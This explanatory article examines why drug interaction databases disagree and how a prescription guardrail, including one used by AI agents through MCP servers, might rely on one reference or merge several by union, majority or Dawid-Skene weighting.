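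Of the five systems in the Hungarian analysis, only Lexicomp rated severity and management separately, and its two ratings nearly always matched. With a few exceptions, such as warfarin-type anticoagulants with NSAIDs, every interaction rated X or D for management was "major" for severity, and every C was "moderate". The difference between harm and manageability may therefore explain less of the disagreement than the definitions suggest. However, all 39 interactions were serious, and the two ratings might differ more often for ordinary interactions.

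Similar scales don't guarantee similar ratings either. Stockley's, Drugs.com and MediQ each have three grades with almost interchangeable definitions, such as "high clinical relevance" and "highly clinically significant". Yet Stockley's rated more than a third of its drug pairs severe, while MediQ rated fewer than 1% severe. Editors interpret words like "high" differently. Stockley's isn't always stricter, though. It rated the combination of the blood pressure drug amlodipine and the cholesterol drug simvastatin as mild, while MediQ rated it moderate and Drugs.com rated it severe.

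Carollo and Trifirò (2026), in *Standardizing and Comparing Management Recommendations for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions*, tested how much disagreement remains once the scales are the same. They took 218 drug pairs from the records of 1,923 patients and translated the advice of six checkers into high, intermediate or low priority, with a fourth category for missing data. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.44, which they call moderate, and rose to 0.72 when they asked only whether a pair was low priority or higher. Part of that rise is automatic, since merging grades removes the disagreements between them. Still, the result suggests checkers agree fairly well on which interactions need attention and less well on what to do about them.

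### Audience, legal caution and updates

The multiple sclerosis study suggests that a reference's intended readers affect what it lists. MediQ is for professionals, while Drugs.com also serves patients, who might find a long list of mild interactions confusing. The study's own counts give this explanation little support, because Drugs.com listed 923 interactions among the patients' drugs, while Stockley's, which is mainly for professionals, listed 706.

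A publisher may fear a lawsuit over a missing warning more than complaints about an unnecessary one. Scheife and colleagues say this may give vendors an incentive to include almost every possible interaction, though they don't measure how often that happens. Caution and evidence can also conflict in official labelling. The US label for ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, has a boxed warning against high doses of aspirin, and Scheife and colleagues cite a published challenge to that warning as an example of labelling that doesn't match the evidence. They advise that references need not follow unsupported label statements, even contraindications. An editor who follows this advice will disagree with one who copies the label to be safe.

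New findings also reach the references at different speeds. Researchers used data mining and laboratory experiments to discover an interaction between lansoprazole, a stomach acid drug, and the antibiotic ceftriaxone. Somogyi-Végh and colleagues found that none of their five sources cited the study. Of two large studies of bleeding and high potassium, only Janusmed cited one. When one reference adopts a finding before others, they disagree until the rest catch up, as the French Thesaurus did in 2020 when it raised its rating for paroxetine with tramadol.

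### Disagreements created by the comparison

Stockley's rated the interaction between betamethasone, a steroid, and fenoterol, an asthma drug, as severe. Drugs.com returned nothing because it had no entry for fenoterol, so its editors had expressed no view on the combination. Such gaps are common for some kinds of medicine. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* reports that 43 psychotropic drugs were missing from Drugs.com, and that tiapride, which doctors use in alcohol withdrawal, was among the drugs missing from the databases.

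Researchers can also discard a distinction that a reference makes. MediQ shows one message for a drug pair that its editors checked and cleared, and another for a pair they have not assessed. The multiple sclerosis study counted both as "no interaction", for simplicity.

Name matching creates false conflicts when one reference lists an ingredient and another lists its salts. DrugBank had separate entries for the antipsychotic zuclopenthixol and two of its chemical forms, so a search for exact names could miss a match. Correcting these mismatches doesn't remove most of the disagreement. After every drug in the NDF-RT comparison was converted to its basic ingredient, DrugBank still contained only 30% of NDF-RT's interactions.

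Missing drugs, mismatched names and misaligned grades produce apparent disagreement. Differences in how much evidence editors require, how far they extend warnings across a drug class and what they count as "severe" are real disagreements, because the editors would still disagree if they reviewed the same pair of drugs together. A guardrail's output does not show which type of disagreement is present. If fenoterol is missing from the reference, the guardrail will pass the prescription just as if an editor had judged it safe, unless the software reports unknown drugs separately.

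### Attempts at a common method

In 2013 and 2014, Scheife and colleagues brought together academics, US officials and staff of several companies that publish competing references, including Epocrates, First Databank and Multum. Their recommendations divide the work into stages:

1. Establish whether the interaction exists. Editors judge the quality of each study and assess case reports with the Drug Interaction Probability Scale (DIPS). Its ten questions cover matters such as whether the timing fits, whether the reaction faded when the patient stopped the drug and whether something else could explain it.
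2. Assess clinical relevance, meaning the size of the effect, how much it varies between patients, how often harm follows and what raises or lowers the risk.
3. Decide what to recommend and how to present it to clinicians.

For the first stage they designed the Drug Interaction Evidence Evaluation instrument, or DRIVE. It sorts evidence into a few simple categories, uses DIPS for case reports, allows reasonable extrapolation from related drugs or laboratory studies, and applies the same standard to statements on drug labels as to published research. Earlier Swedish-Finnish and Dutch systems had combined the question of whether an interaction exists with whether it is clinically relevant, which the group thought made them too complicated.

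A later test of a simple evidence instrument of this kind found poor agreement. Fourteen experts judged whether each of 34 pieces of evidence, covering five drug pairs, was sufficient to establish an interaction. They missed the target of 70% agreement on 22 of the 34, and AC1 for the five pairs overall was only 0.24. All the experts had the same evidence, so differences in what they had read cannot explain the result. Their comments suggested that they had trouble classifying studies and case reports, and judging evidence without also considering clinical relevance. DRIVE's main simplification was to keep evidence and clinical relevance separate.

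A different structured method did better in a narrower test. In *Validation of a transparent decision model to rate drug interactions*, the model's ratings matched a clinical pharmacologist's in 156 of 200 cases (kappa 0.69), but a commercial database's in only 94 (kappa 0.32). Matching one specialist is much easier than getting 14 to agree, so the study doesn't show that competing editorial teams would reach the same ratings.

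ORCA sorts interactions by management decision into five classes: contraindicated, two grades of conditional use, minimal risk, and no interaction. Banda, Beyan and colleagues recommend it as part of a standard format for interaction entries in *A Minimum Representation of Potential Drug-Drug Interaction Knowledge and Evidence* (2019). They would let an entry have more than one class if each is tied to a stated patient context. A drug pair could then be contraindicated for one group of patients and acceptable with monitoring for another, which would remove conflicts that arise when two references are written with different patients in mind. Somogyi-Végh and colleagues used ORCA's ratings but did not test whether different experts assign the same classes.

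Even when references share a term, their definitions can differ. In the second round of the STAR-DDI survey, everyone who answered accepted a "contraindicated" category for interactions that may cause severe harm without professional management. In ORCA, a drug pair is contraindicated when its risk outweighs its benefit. A useful combination that is dangerous without monitoring but safe with it would be contraindicated under the STAR-DDI wording but not under ORCA's.

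Disagreement may even increase if only one publisher adopts the 2015 recommendations. Merative states that Micromedex follows them and uses both DRIVE and DIPS. If Micromedex drops interactions that are based on animal data while its competitors keep them, the lists will differ more.

### Errors, missing evidence and value judgements

The real disagreements come from factual error, missing evidence or value judgement. Many involve more than one of these causes, but each cause calls for a different remedy.

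| Cause of the disagreement | Kind | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A reference omits a well-established interaction or hasn't caught up with new findings | Factual error | Better editing |
| Nobody has studied the pair, or only a related drug | Missing evidence | Research |
| Nobody knows how often harm occurs | Missing evidence | Research, if the harm is common enough to measure |
| Editors require different amounts of proof | Value judgement | An agreed standard |
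| Editors differ on how much risk counts as severe, or fear lawsuits more | Value judgement | An agreed standard |

In 2014, neither DrugBank nor NDF-RT listed the interaction between milnacipran, which raises serotonin, and selegiline, which slows serotonin's breakdown, although the government panel's list did. New research would add little here, because the danger is already known and the editors only have to add the pair. Removing a false entry is harder. Scheife and colleagues warn that an error from a mistaken case report is very difficult to correct once it has spread to labels and compendia.

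The references disagree about omeprazole with methadone mainly because evidence is missing. A study that measured methadone levels, magnesium and the QT interval in patients taking both drugs could settle most of the disagreement, but only if editors acted on it. Researchers have done similar work on citalopram with fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug. Stockley's and Drugs.com rated that pair severe because of the risk to heart rhythm, but clinical studies found no more abnormal electrocardiograms in patients who took fingolimod with citalopram's type of antidepressant than in those who took fingolimod alone.

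Clinical studies will probably never document some potentially dangerous interactions, and the Swedish-Finnish system has a separate documentation grade for these. Even for warfarin with NSAIDs, one of the best-known interactions, Banda and colleagues give the frequency of harm as "unknown". Until evidence exists, an editor must make a value judgement about whether to risk warning about a harmless drug pair or omitting a warning about a dangerous one.

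Better estimates would not settle every conflict. For antidepressants like citalopram taken with an NSAID like ibuprofen, Scheife and colleagues cite an estimate of one extra stomach or upper gut bleed for every 179 high-risk patients, such as older people or those who have bled before. For low-risk patients the estimate is one in 645, with a plausible range from 387 to 1,152. A larger study could narrow that range, but two editors could both accept the result and still keep different ratings. One might think one serious bleed in 645 patients justifies a severe rating, while the other might think such a warning would distract doctors from greater dangers.

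## Relying on one authority

The simplest response to disagreement between the references is to choose one and follow it everywhere. A guardrail that used only Micromedex would allow omeprazole with methadone every time, and nobody would have to settle the conflict with Epocrates. The case for this approach holds even if the chosen reference is wrong about some pairs, as long as the system behaves predictably and someone can find and fix its mistakes.

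A rule such as "block every major interaction" works consistently only if "major" always means the same thing. If some ratings came from Micromedex and others from Lexicomp, the guardrail would block or allow the combination of the anticoagulant apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac depending on which source rated it. With one source, every rating follows the same editorial policy.

Errors are also easier to trace with a single source. When the guardrail blocks a prescription, its log can record the entry that caused the block and the version of the database. A pharmacist who disagrees can read that entry and report it to the publisher, which can correct it for all its customers. With several sources, someone first has to work out which entry decided the outcome, and no publisher is responsible for how the builder combined them.

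Publishers also pay people to keep up with new research. Merative's *The knowledge layer imperative* describes a knowledge base that pharmacists, nurses, toxicologists and physicians update daily. Merative argues that developers create fragmentation and inconsistency when they combine several narrow data sources. Merative sells a single source, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But researchers who compare references do find mismatched grades and drug names.

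Regular updates can change the verdict on the same prescription. *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions* (Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues, 2018) describes such a change at outpatient clinics in Boston. In 2009, prescribing the cholesterol drug simvastatin with the antifungal ketoconazole produced only an information message. By 2011, it produced a "hard stop", an alert the prescriber cannot override. Anyone reviewing an old decision therefore needs to know which version of the source the system used.

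### Drug references for AI agents

In 2026, three publishers began offering their drug data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside databases and tools. To check two drugs, an agent sends a request to the publisher's MCP server, which retrieves the relevant content and returns it in a structured format (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

First Databank's MedProof MCP, a service that gives AI agents access to the company's drug database, became generally available in April (Pennic, 2026, *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge*). Agents can use it for drug interactions and dosing guidance, for example, according to a report of the same title (HLTH, 2026). One early customer is Artera, whose patient communication platform serves more than 100 million patients. First Databank also plans an agent that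 turns spoken consultations into structured prescriptions. A pilot in Utah, in which an AI system renews prescriptions, already uses First Databank to screen them.

In February, Wolters Kluwer (2026) opened an MCP server for its Medi-Span database to selected developers. The server supplies drug content, dosing limits and decision logic, according to the company's press release. Christian Hartman, a vice president at the company, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health pushes deeper into agentic AI to tackle medication workflows* that early uses could include checking for interactions and duplicate treatments. He argued that accuracy and consistency are essential because these systems can affect medication decisions at scale. In *Automated medication workflows call for structured, AI-ready intelligence*, the company also makes the case for traceability, promising developers a clear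 view of the content an AI system used.

Merative has opened a limited early access programme for Micromedex. The company says MCP lets an agent get immediate answers about interactions, dosing and which drugs can share an intravenous line. It advises buyers to ask how a vendor grades evidence and how quickly a clinician resolves a conflict between a new study and existing guidance. DrugBank has a similar MCP server, which was in limited release, with general availability planned for the third quarter of 2026, according to a project page from ITEA 4, a European research programme.

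The publishers mostly compare their data with what a general-purpose language model produces unaided. That is a good argument for giving an agent a drug reference, but it doesn't help a builder choose which one. In the simulation by Fung and colleagues, Micromedex produced almost six times as many alerts as First Databank on the same prescriptions. Two agents built on the same language model but using different references could therefore differ greatly in how often they stop a prescription.

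MCP standardises how the agent sends requests and how the server replies, but not the medical content of the replies. It also makes a second reference easier to connect, so adopting it doesn't commit a builder to a single authority. A connection alone isn't a guardrail, because an agent that decides for itself when to send a request may never send one. The builder has to make the check run on every prescription, whether or not the agent requests it.

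### Choosing the reference

Librarians and pharmacists have long had to decide which references to pay for, and some researchers have tested the products for them. In *Evaluation of resources for analyzing drug interactions*, Patel and Beckett (2016) looked up 100 interactions in seven references: 82 between two drugs and 18 between a drug and a dietary supplement. They gathered candidates from review articles, a practice report and a textbook, and three experts helped them narrow the list to interactions that were common or clinically relevant. They did not use any of the seven references to choose the sample, because that would have favoured the one they used.

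Each reference received three main scores. Scope is the share of the 100 interactions that the reference has an entry for. Completeness is the number of these five items that an entry includes: the mechanism, the severity, the effect on the patient, the strength of the documentation and what to do. Consistency is the share of a reference's entries that match the information in most of the references.

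Beckett, Martin and colleagues later tested the same seven products on 159 interactions between medicines and drugs of abuse, such as cocaine and heroin (*Evaluation of drug information resources for interactions between therapeutic drugs*, 2020). This time they measured consistency separately for severity and for recommended action. The table shows how much the scores changed.

| Reference | Scope, common interactions | Consistency, common interactions | Scope, drugs of abuse | Severity consistency, drugs of abuse |
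|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicomp | 97% | 53% | 43% | 83% |
| Clinical Pharmacology | 97% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| Micromedex | 93% | 70% | 18% | 42% |
| Stockley's | 85% | 42% | 43% | 31% |
| Facts & Comparisons | 80% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| *Drug Interaction Facts* | 79% | 47% | 4% | 43% |
| *Drug Interactions Analysis and Management* | 67% | 43% | 1% | – |

In 2016 Micromedex had the most complete entries and the highest consistency, and its scope was close to the best. A builder who chose it for those reasons would have had entries for only 28 of the 159 interactions with drugs of abuse.

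References rank differently in other fields. *Potential Psychotropic and COVID-19 Drug Interactions* tested six references on 181 interactions. PEPID, a clinical reference, listed 79% of them, Micromedex 47% and UpToDate 39%. According to Beckett and colleagues, UpToDate's interaction checker contains the same information as Lexicomp, so the content that came joint first in 2016 came last here. *Assessing Consistency of Drug-Drug Interaction-Related Information Across Various Drug Information Resources* reports that UpToDate had entries for all 50 pairs in a test of combinations common in general practice. The established references cover everyday combinations well, and the choice between them matters most for specialised ones. A builder should therefore test candidates on the drugs the system will handle.

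These scores are a limited guide for guardrails because the test did not penalise false alarms. The researchers looked up only interactions that experts considered real and relevant, so scope resembles sensitivity. A reference that listed every possible pair of drugs would have a scope of 100%.

Consistency measures how often a reference agrees with the majority, so a reference scores lower when it is right and the majority is wrong. Even the most consistent reference in 2016 differed from the majority in about three entries out of ten. In the drugs of abuse study, Lexicomp and Clinical Pharmacology supplied most of the severity ratings, so the majority often consisted largely of those two, and their high consistency may mainly reflect their agreement with each other.

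Completeness may be more useful, since a guardrail can't apply a threshold to a missing rating. In 2016 the print edition of Stockley's recommended an action for 92% of the interactions it covered but stated a severity for about 1%, so a guardrail that blocks on severity could not have used it. Clinical Pharmacology nearly always gave a severity but almost never stated how well documented the interaction was, so it would not have worked for a guardrail that ignores poorly documented interactions.

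Choosing a publisher doesn't determine which reference the guardrail will use. In 2016, scope was 97% for Lexicomp, 80% for Facts & Comparisons and 67% for *Drug Interactions Analysis and Management*, all published by Wolters Kluwer. The company now offers AI developers Medi-Span, which neither study tested.

### Short lists agreed by experts

A guardrail can also rely on a panel of experts who agree on a short list of the most dangerous interactions. An American partnership published a list of 25 in 2004. *Compendia disagree on drug-drug interactions* describes how the researchers collected candidates from compendia and the literature and wrote an evidence report on each. A panel then rated the candidates through a modified Delphi process, in which experts usually score items over several rounds to reach a group judgement. Pharmacy Times' *A Population Based Approach to Improving Patient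 Safety* reports that the list helped shape a measure of how well US health plans avoid dangerous combinations.

The ONC, the federal agency whose list Fung and colleagues used, commissioned the US high-priority list in 2010, and it appeared in 2012. Progress on better alerts had stalled because clinicians and system designers disagreed and feared liability for warnings used incorrectly, according to a federal summary of Phansalkar, Desai, Bell and colleagues (2012), *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records*. A panel chose 15 interactions for the list and recommended that every electronic record system warn about them.

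Most of the 15 entries name classes of drugs. Five combine monoamine oxidase (MAO) inhibitors, an older type of antidepressant, with other antidepressants, opioids, amphetamines or migraine drugs. Others pair statins with drugs that inhibit the liver enzyme CYP3A4, or two drugs that each lengthen the QT interval. Omeprazole's class is on the list because it interacts with the HIV drug atazanavir.

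The panel assessed each candidate on factors including its severity in existing databases, its consequences, what puts a patient at risk and whether an alternative treatment exists. As part of the same project, Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues reviewed 20 years of literature and discussed the results with 15 experts (*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, 2013). Six came from academic centres and five from database publishers, including First Databank and Wolters Kluwer. The others came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a Boston hospital group, the Food and Drug Administration and a pharmacists' society.

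The experts agreed on five criteria: severity, probability, clinical implications, patient characteristics and evidence. They gave particular weight to patient characteristics, such as kidney function, and to details of the treatment, such as dose and timing, neither of which appears in a list of drug classes. The publishers explained that they cannot easily write rules about a patient's condition because they don't control how each hospital records it, and because clinicians define terms such as "renal failure" differently. The experts also thought that an alert should include guidance on managing the interaction, but that an interaction should not be rated less severe because it is manageable. ORCA takes nearly the opposite approach, classifying interactions by how they should be managed.

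When the panel chose the list, it considered how severely existing databases rated each candidate. The near-complete coverage that Fung and colleagues found is partly a result of that process, so it is weaker evidence that independent editors reached the same conclusions.

Someone also has to decide which drugs belong to each class on a list of classes. One version of the high-priority list contains 360 pairs of individual drugs, while Cornu and colleagues counted 742. The gap probably reflects different decisions about class membership. For example, omeprazole and methadone are on the list only if omeprazole, which affects heart rhythm indirectly, counts as a QT-prolonging drug.

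A companion list, published in *Drug-drug interactions that should be noninterruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue* (Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013), identifies 33 class pairs whose interactions don't justify interrupting the clinician. The researchers started with 4,077 drug pairs that had produced 158,794 alerts in six months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive*. The 33 class pairs accounted for 36% of the interactions displayed at one institution. They include omeprazole with benzodiazepines and anticoagulants with statins, but Micromedex rates one anticoagulant-statin combination, dabigatran with atorvastatin, as major and advises against it. A builder who used Micromedex for ratings and the companion list to reduce alerts would have to decide which takes precedence.

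The two lists deliberately cover only the extremes, so a guardrail that uses them alone still needs a default for everything in between. This gap may be acceptable for some projects. *Utilizing the Wikidata System to Improve the Quality of Medical Content*, which supplied drug interactions to an open database linked to Wikipedia, used the high-priority list to avoid overloading the database with minor or poorly supported interactions. The stakes are higher for an AI system that renews prescriptions, because a prescription may go through without further checks if neither list mentions the drug pair.

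A longer list of critical interactions covers more cases, but other references tend to agree with less of it. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a health system for US veterans, classified 982 drug interactions as critical. *Comparison of critical drug-drug interaction listings* (Olvey, Clauschee and Malone, 2010) compared them with the listings in two compendia, Micromedex and *Drug Interactions: Analysis and Management*. Only 136, about 14%, were critical in all three sources. The choice of compendia may have lowered that figure, because *Drug Interactions: Analysis and Management* had the narrowest scope of the seven references that Patel and Beckett later tested. Even so, for each of the other 846 interactions, at least one of the two compendia either omitted it or did not classify it as critical.

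### What hospitals did with the lists

Hospitals adopted the high-priority list unevenly. For *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records*, McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues (2016) entered simulated orders into 19 systems at 13 US sites. The systems produced alerts for 69% of the high-priority drug pairs, with a range of 27% to 93%. Alerts differed even between sites using the same vendor's record system.

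Cornu and colleagues compared five hospital record systems in four countries, mostly using data from 2009 to 2012, so they could not measure how quickly hospitals responded to the list. Their results show how much two systems can differ even when both appear to cover the same interaction. The two Boston systems had alerts for all 15 class pairs, the British and Korean systems for 11 each, and the Belgian system for 9. Researchers in Boston had helped create the list, which makes the Boston systems' full score less impressive.

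The numbers differed much more for individual drugs. Of the 742 combinations, the two Boston systems had alerts for 462 and 441, the British system for 111, the Korean system for 53 and the Belgian system for 52. One entry on the high-priority list pairs the cancer drug irinotecan with strong CYP3A4 inhibitors, and Cornu and colleagues counted 23 of these inhibitors. Each Boston system listed only ketoconazole and the Korean system listed only atazanavir, so a hospital could truthfully report that it had implemented the entry while warning about one of the 23 drugs.

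The systems also differed on severity. The Belgian database listed quinidine, a heart rhythm drug, as contraindicated with methadone. The Boston systems showed an alert that the prescriber could override, and the British and Korean systems did not include the combination.

Prescribers overrode between 57% and 83% of the high-priority alerts that interrupted them and allowed an override. In four of the five systems, most of the overrides involved statins with CYP3A4 inhibitors. The study doesn't establish how many of these decisions were safe. But if a guardrail blocked every such prescription instead of issuing an alert, it would stop many that prescribers had chosen to continue, even though it covered only interactions that experts consider dangerous.

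### Omissions and local repairs

The main objection to relying on one authority is that the guardrail inherits the source's omissions and nobody sees them. If DrugBank lacks an interaction, a guardrail that uses only DrugBank has no other source to reveal the gap, so it allows the combination for every patient who takes those drugs. If many AI products use the same database, one omission could affect all of them.

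Having one publisher responsible for corrections helps less with missing warnings than with false alarms, because a publisher that relies on customer reports will tend to hear about false alarms more often. A doctor who sees a pointless warning can complain immediately. When a warning is missing, nobody has a reason to complain until a patient is harmed, and even then the staff may not suspect a drug interaction.

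Defenders of a single source can reply that the organisation using it can audit it and add what is missing. Researchers did this kind of audit when they tested DrugBank and NDF-RT against the high-priority list. A hospital using NDF-RT could have added a single rule to fix most of the irinotecan omissions they found.

Organisations can also build audit lists for their own patients. *Clinically Relevant Interactions with Anti-Infectives on Intensive Care Units* began with interactions that pharmacists had recorded in German intensive care units over 13.5 years. The researchers identified 88 recurring combinations involving antibiotics and similar drugs, and asked a panel of senior hospital pharmacists to rate them. The panel agreed on 59% in the first round and 93% after the second, and considered 65 clinically relevant. A guardrail for intensive care should recognise those 65, whichever reference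 it uses.

Editing the database locally takes time that many organisations don't have. The experts consulted by Phansalkar and colleagues warned that reviewing the literature and agreeing changes with clinicians is expensive. A hospital may have to check its changes again each time the publisher updates the database. Local specialists also disagree about which interactions are critical, so editing can move the dispute from the publishers to a hospital committee.

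Hospitals also use local control to remove warnings. The Belgian hospital's commercial database contained 619 of the 742 high-priority combinations, but the hospital had activated alerts for only 52. As a result, the system displayed 215 of a possible 3,648 high-priority alerts. The British hospital had activated 111 of the 212 combinations in its database. Some gaps had reasonable explanations. The British system had no rule for the sleeping pill ramelteon because the drug is not licensed in the UK. But an auditor who examined only the Belgian database would have concluded that it covered the list well, so the audit has to test what the running system does, as McEvoy and colleagues did with their simulated orders.

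Local changes also weaken the case for a single source. Once a hospital has edited the database, the publisher is no longer responsible for every verdict, and two hospitals with the same reference may treat the same prescription differently. A builder can limit these problems by recording each change with a reason and an owner, and rerunning the audit after every update.

An audit also has to compare the source with something else. A short expert list is easy to use, but it reveals only the omissions its authors already knew were dangerous. A second compendium would reveal many more differences, and the builder would then have to decide which reference to believe about each one.

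## Merging several references

A builder can merge several references to avoid missing interactions that one publisher omits. Each compendium contains pairs that the others lack, so the union rule (warn if any source lists the pair) misses the fewest known interactions. Under this rule, adding another reference never removes a warning.

A second reference can catch serious omissions in the first. *Identification of Drug Interaction Adverse Events in Patients With COVID-19* tested five drug interaction checkers on interactions from published cases. Four of them warned strongly against combining amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors gave to COVID-19 patients. The fifth, Lexicomp, found no interaction, so a guardrail that used only Lexicomp would have allowed the combination.

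Suriyapakorn, Chairat and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications*, advise pharmacists to use at least two databases. They checked 84 drugs for metabolic syndrome (a cluster of conditions that includes high blood pressure and high blood sugar) and its complications. Drugs.com listed 1,122 interaction pairs and Micromedex listed 724, which together made 1,285 distinct pairs. Drugs.com lacked 163 of these, and Micromedex lacked 561. Carollo and colleagues and Shareef and colleagues also recommend consulting more than one reference.

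Most of the missing pairs were moderate. Micromedex rated 18 of the 163 major or contraindicated, and Drugs.com rated 9 of the 561 major. Some of these pairs were in both databases under different drug names. Micromedex listed metoprolol succinate and metoprolol tartrate, two forms of the same blood pressure drug, separately with clonidine, diltiazem and verapamil, while Drugs.com listed metoprolol with the same three drugs. Both databases rated all of these combinations major, but the study counted them as six omissions from Drugs.com and three from Micromedex.

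A builder therefore has to match drug names before merging. Under the union rule, a mismatch like this one only produces duplicate entries, but under a rule that requires two references to agree, it could suppress a warning that both support.

Some of the remaining serious omissions look more important than others. Micromedex did not list an interaction between amiloride and spironolactone, two diuretics that make the body retain potassium. Drugs.com did not list one between metformin and pioglitazone, which Micromedex rated major although doctors routinely combine the two drugs for diabetes. A pharmacist who consults both databases can tell these cases apart, but a guardrail needs a rule for combining the databases.

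### Union, majority and unanimity

The simplest rules count how many references list a pair. In the UAE anticoagulant study, the three databases together listed 1,143 different pairs, and the union rule would warn about all of them. The majority rule would warn about 344 pairs, of which 237 were in exactly two databases and 107 were in all three. A unanimity rule, which requires every database to list the pair, would warn about only those 107.

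| Database | Pairs listed | Also in at least one other database |
|---|---|---|
| Micromedex | 414 | 281 (68%) |
| Lexicomp | 582 | 298 (51%) |
| Drugs.com | 598 | 216 (36%) |

The majority rule would warn about fewer pairs than any of the three databases does alone. It would discard almost two thirds of the pairs in Drugs.com and about a third of those in Micromedex. A builder who merges references this way to avoid omissions could therefore end up with more omissions than if they had used a single database.

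The number of references also changes how strict the majority rule is. With two references, "more than half" means both, so the rule would keep only 561 of the 1,285 pairs in the metabolic syndrome study. A pair must appear in two of three references or three of four, so adding a fourth reference can remove a warning that two of the first three supported.

Of the five checkers, only INTERCheck WEB and Epocrates list an interaction between omeprazole and methadone, so the union rule produces a warning and the majority rule does not. A builder who used only three of the five could choose from ten combinations. The union rule would produce a warning in nine of them and the majority rule in three. The union rule would miss the interaction only with Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com, the three databases that Shareef and colleagues used.

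A change by one publisher could reverse the majority result. Drugs.com's report *Drug Interactions between methadone and Vimovo* rates the interaction between methadone and esomeprazole as major, because esomeprazole may raise methadone levels. Esomeprazole is one of the two mirror-image forms that make up omeprazole. If Drugs.com gave methadone with omeprazole the same rating, three of the five checkers would list the pair and the majority rule would produce a warning.

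The majority rule counts every omission as a vote against the interaction, but a missing entry may mean only that nobody has studied the pair in people. Merative, for example, excludes pairs from Micromedex when the only evidence comes from animals or the laboratory, but it also excludes "negative" interactions, presumably pairs that studies have cleared. A builder can leave a reference out of the count when it doesn't cover one of the drugs, but most other omissions remain ambiguous.

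### Merging severity ratings

For each pair on the merged list, the guardrail needs a single severity rating or a decision about whether to act. It could use the highest rating, use the median, or count how many ratings reach an action threshold. The examples below come from the anticoagulant study and use "major" as the threshold.

| Pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com | Highest | Median | Ratings at threshold |
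|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin and dabigatran | Major | Minor | Minor | Major | Minor | 1 of 3 |
| Amiodarone and clopidogrel | Major | Minor | Moderate | Major | Moderate | 1 of 3 |
| Apixaban and celecoxib | Major | Moderate | Major | Major | Major | 2 of 3 |
| Cabergoline and quetiapine | Moderate | Moderate | Major | Major | Moderate | 1 of 3 |

Taking the highest rating gives the strictest reference the most influence. Micromedex rated 65 of the 107 shared pairs major, so at least 65 would be major after merging. Based on the published counts, at most 31 would be major if the median rating were used instead.

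Using the highest rating may also add little to the strictest reference. *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID* (Meakleartmongkol, Tangpanithandee and colleagues, 2023) compared Micromedex and Drugs.com on 60 drugs. Micromedex rated 191 pairs major or contraindicated, Drugs.com rated 93 major, and 77 pairs were in both groups. Using the highest rating would therefore produce 207 serious pairs, only 16 more than Micromedex alone.

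The median reduces the influence of one strict reference, but a very lenient one can distort it. In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, MediQ rated hardly any pairs severe. With MediQ included, the median of the three databases would almost never be severe unless Stockley's and Drugs.com both rated the pair severe.

The median also depends on how the builder treats omissions. For omeprazole with methadone, the median of the two available ratings is severe. If the three omissions count as the lowest possible rating, the median is "not listed" and the guardrail does nothing.

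If all three references list a drug pair and have the same threshold, requiring two ratings above that threshold gives the same result as taking the median. Counting ratings also lets the builder set a different threshold for each reference. For example, Drugs.com usually advises against combinations it rates "moderate", so that rating could count as a reason to block. The rule can also count management advice instead of severity. All three databases advise against combining cabergoline, which mimics dopamine, with the antipsychotic quetiapine, but only Drugs.com rates the pair major. A guardrail would therefore block the pair if it counted advice to avoid it, but not if it counted major ratings.

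Translating grades into actions can introduce errors. Shareef and colleagues put "therapy modification" in the same category as "avoid", but caution that grouped terms may not reflect the same clinical threshold. Some grades have no single translation. In Wolters Kluwer's *Using the Interactions Module*, a "moderate" risk rating can mean either moderate harm with reasonable evidence or major harm with very limited evidence. A builder who merges only the overall rating loses that distinction.

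### Weighted voting and the Dawid-Skene method

These rules give every reference an equal vote, but some references may be more accurate than others. Weighted voting adjusts for this by using each reference's sensitivity and false alarm rate. It starts with the odds that any given pair is a real interaction. If a reference lists the pair, the odds are multiplied by:

sensitivity / false alarm rate

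If the reference omits the pair, the multiplier is:

(1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false alarm rate)

For example, a reference with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% multiplies the odds by 16 when it lists a pair and by about 0.21 when it doesn't.

Calculating these rates normally requires an answer key, and the references disagree about what the answers are. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way around this in 1979, for combining the conflicting judgements of several clinicians. Their method estimates the hidden true answers and each source's error rates in alternation:

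1. Guess which pairs are real interactions, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and calculate each reference's sensitivity and false alarm rate, along with the share of pairs that are real.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each pair is real.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each pair in proportion to its probability, until the figures stop changing.

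The anticoagulant counts can serve as an example. The method also requires the number of pairs that none of the databases lists. The study doesn't give that number, so suppose there were 3,000 possible pairs in total. Majority vote labels 344 of them as real. Micromedex lists 281 of those, for a sensitivity of 82%, and 133 of the other 2,656, for a false alarm rate of 5%. Sensitivity and false alarm rate are 87% and 11% for Lexicomp, and 63% and 14% for Drugs.com.

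Now take a pair that Lexicomp and Drugs.com list but Micromedex omits. The starting odds are 344 to 2,656, or about 0.13. The omission from Micromedex multiplies them by 0.19, the Lexicomp listing by 8.1 and the Drugs.com listing by 4.4. The resulting odds are about 0.88. The majority rule would have accepted this pair, but after one round the method gives it a 47% probability of being real.

Further rounds reduce the probability to 10%. The table shows the final results, including what they would be with 10,000 possible pairs instead of 3,000.

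| Databases that list the pair | Number of pairs | Probability it is real (3,000 possible) | Probability it is real (10,000 possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 107 | 97% | Over 99% |
| Micromedex and Lexicomp | 128 | 87% | 98% |
| Micromedex and Drugs.com | 46 | 52% | 93% |
| Lexicomp and Drugs.com | 63 | 10% | 86% |
| Micromedex only | 133 | 20% | 38% |
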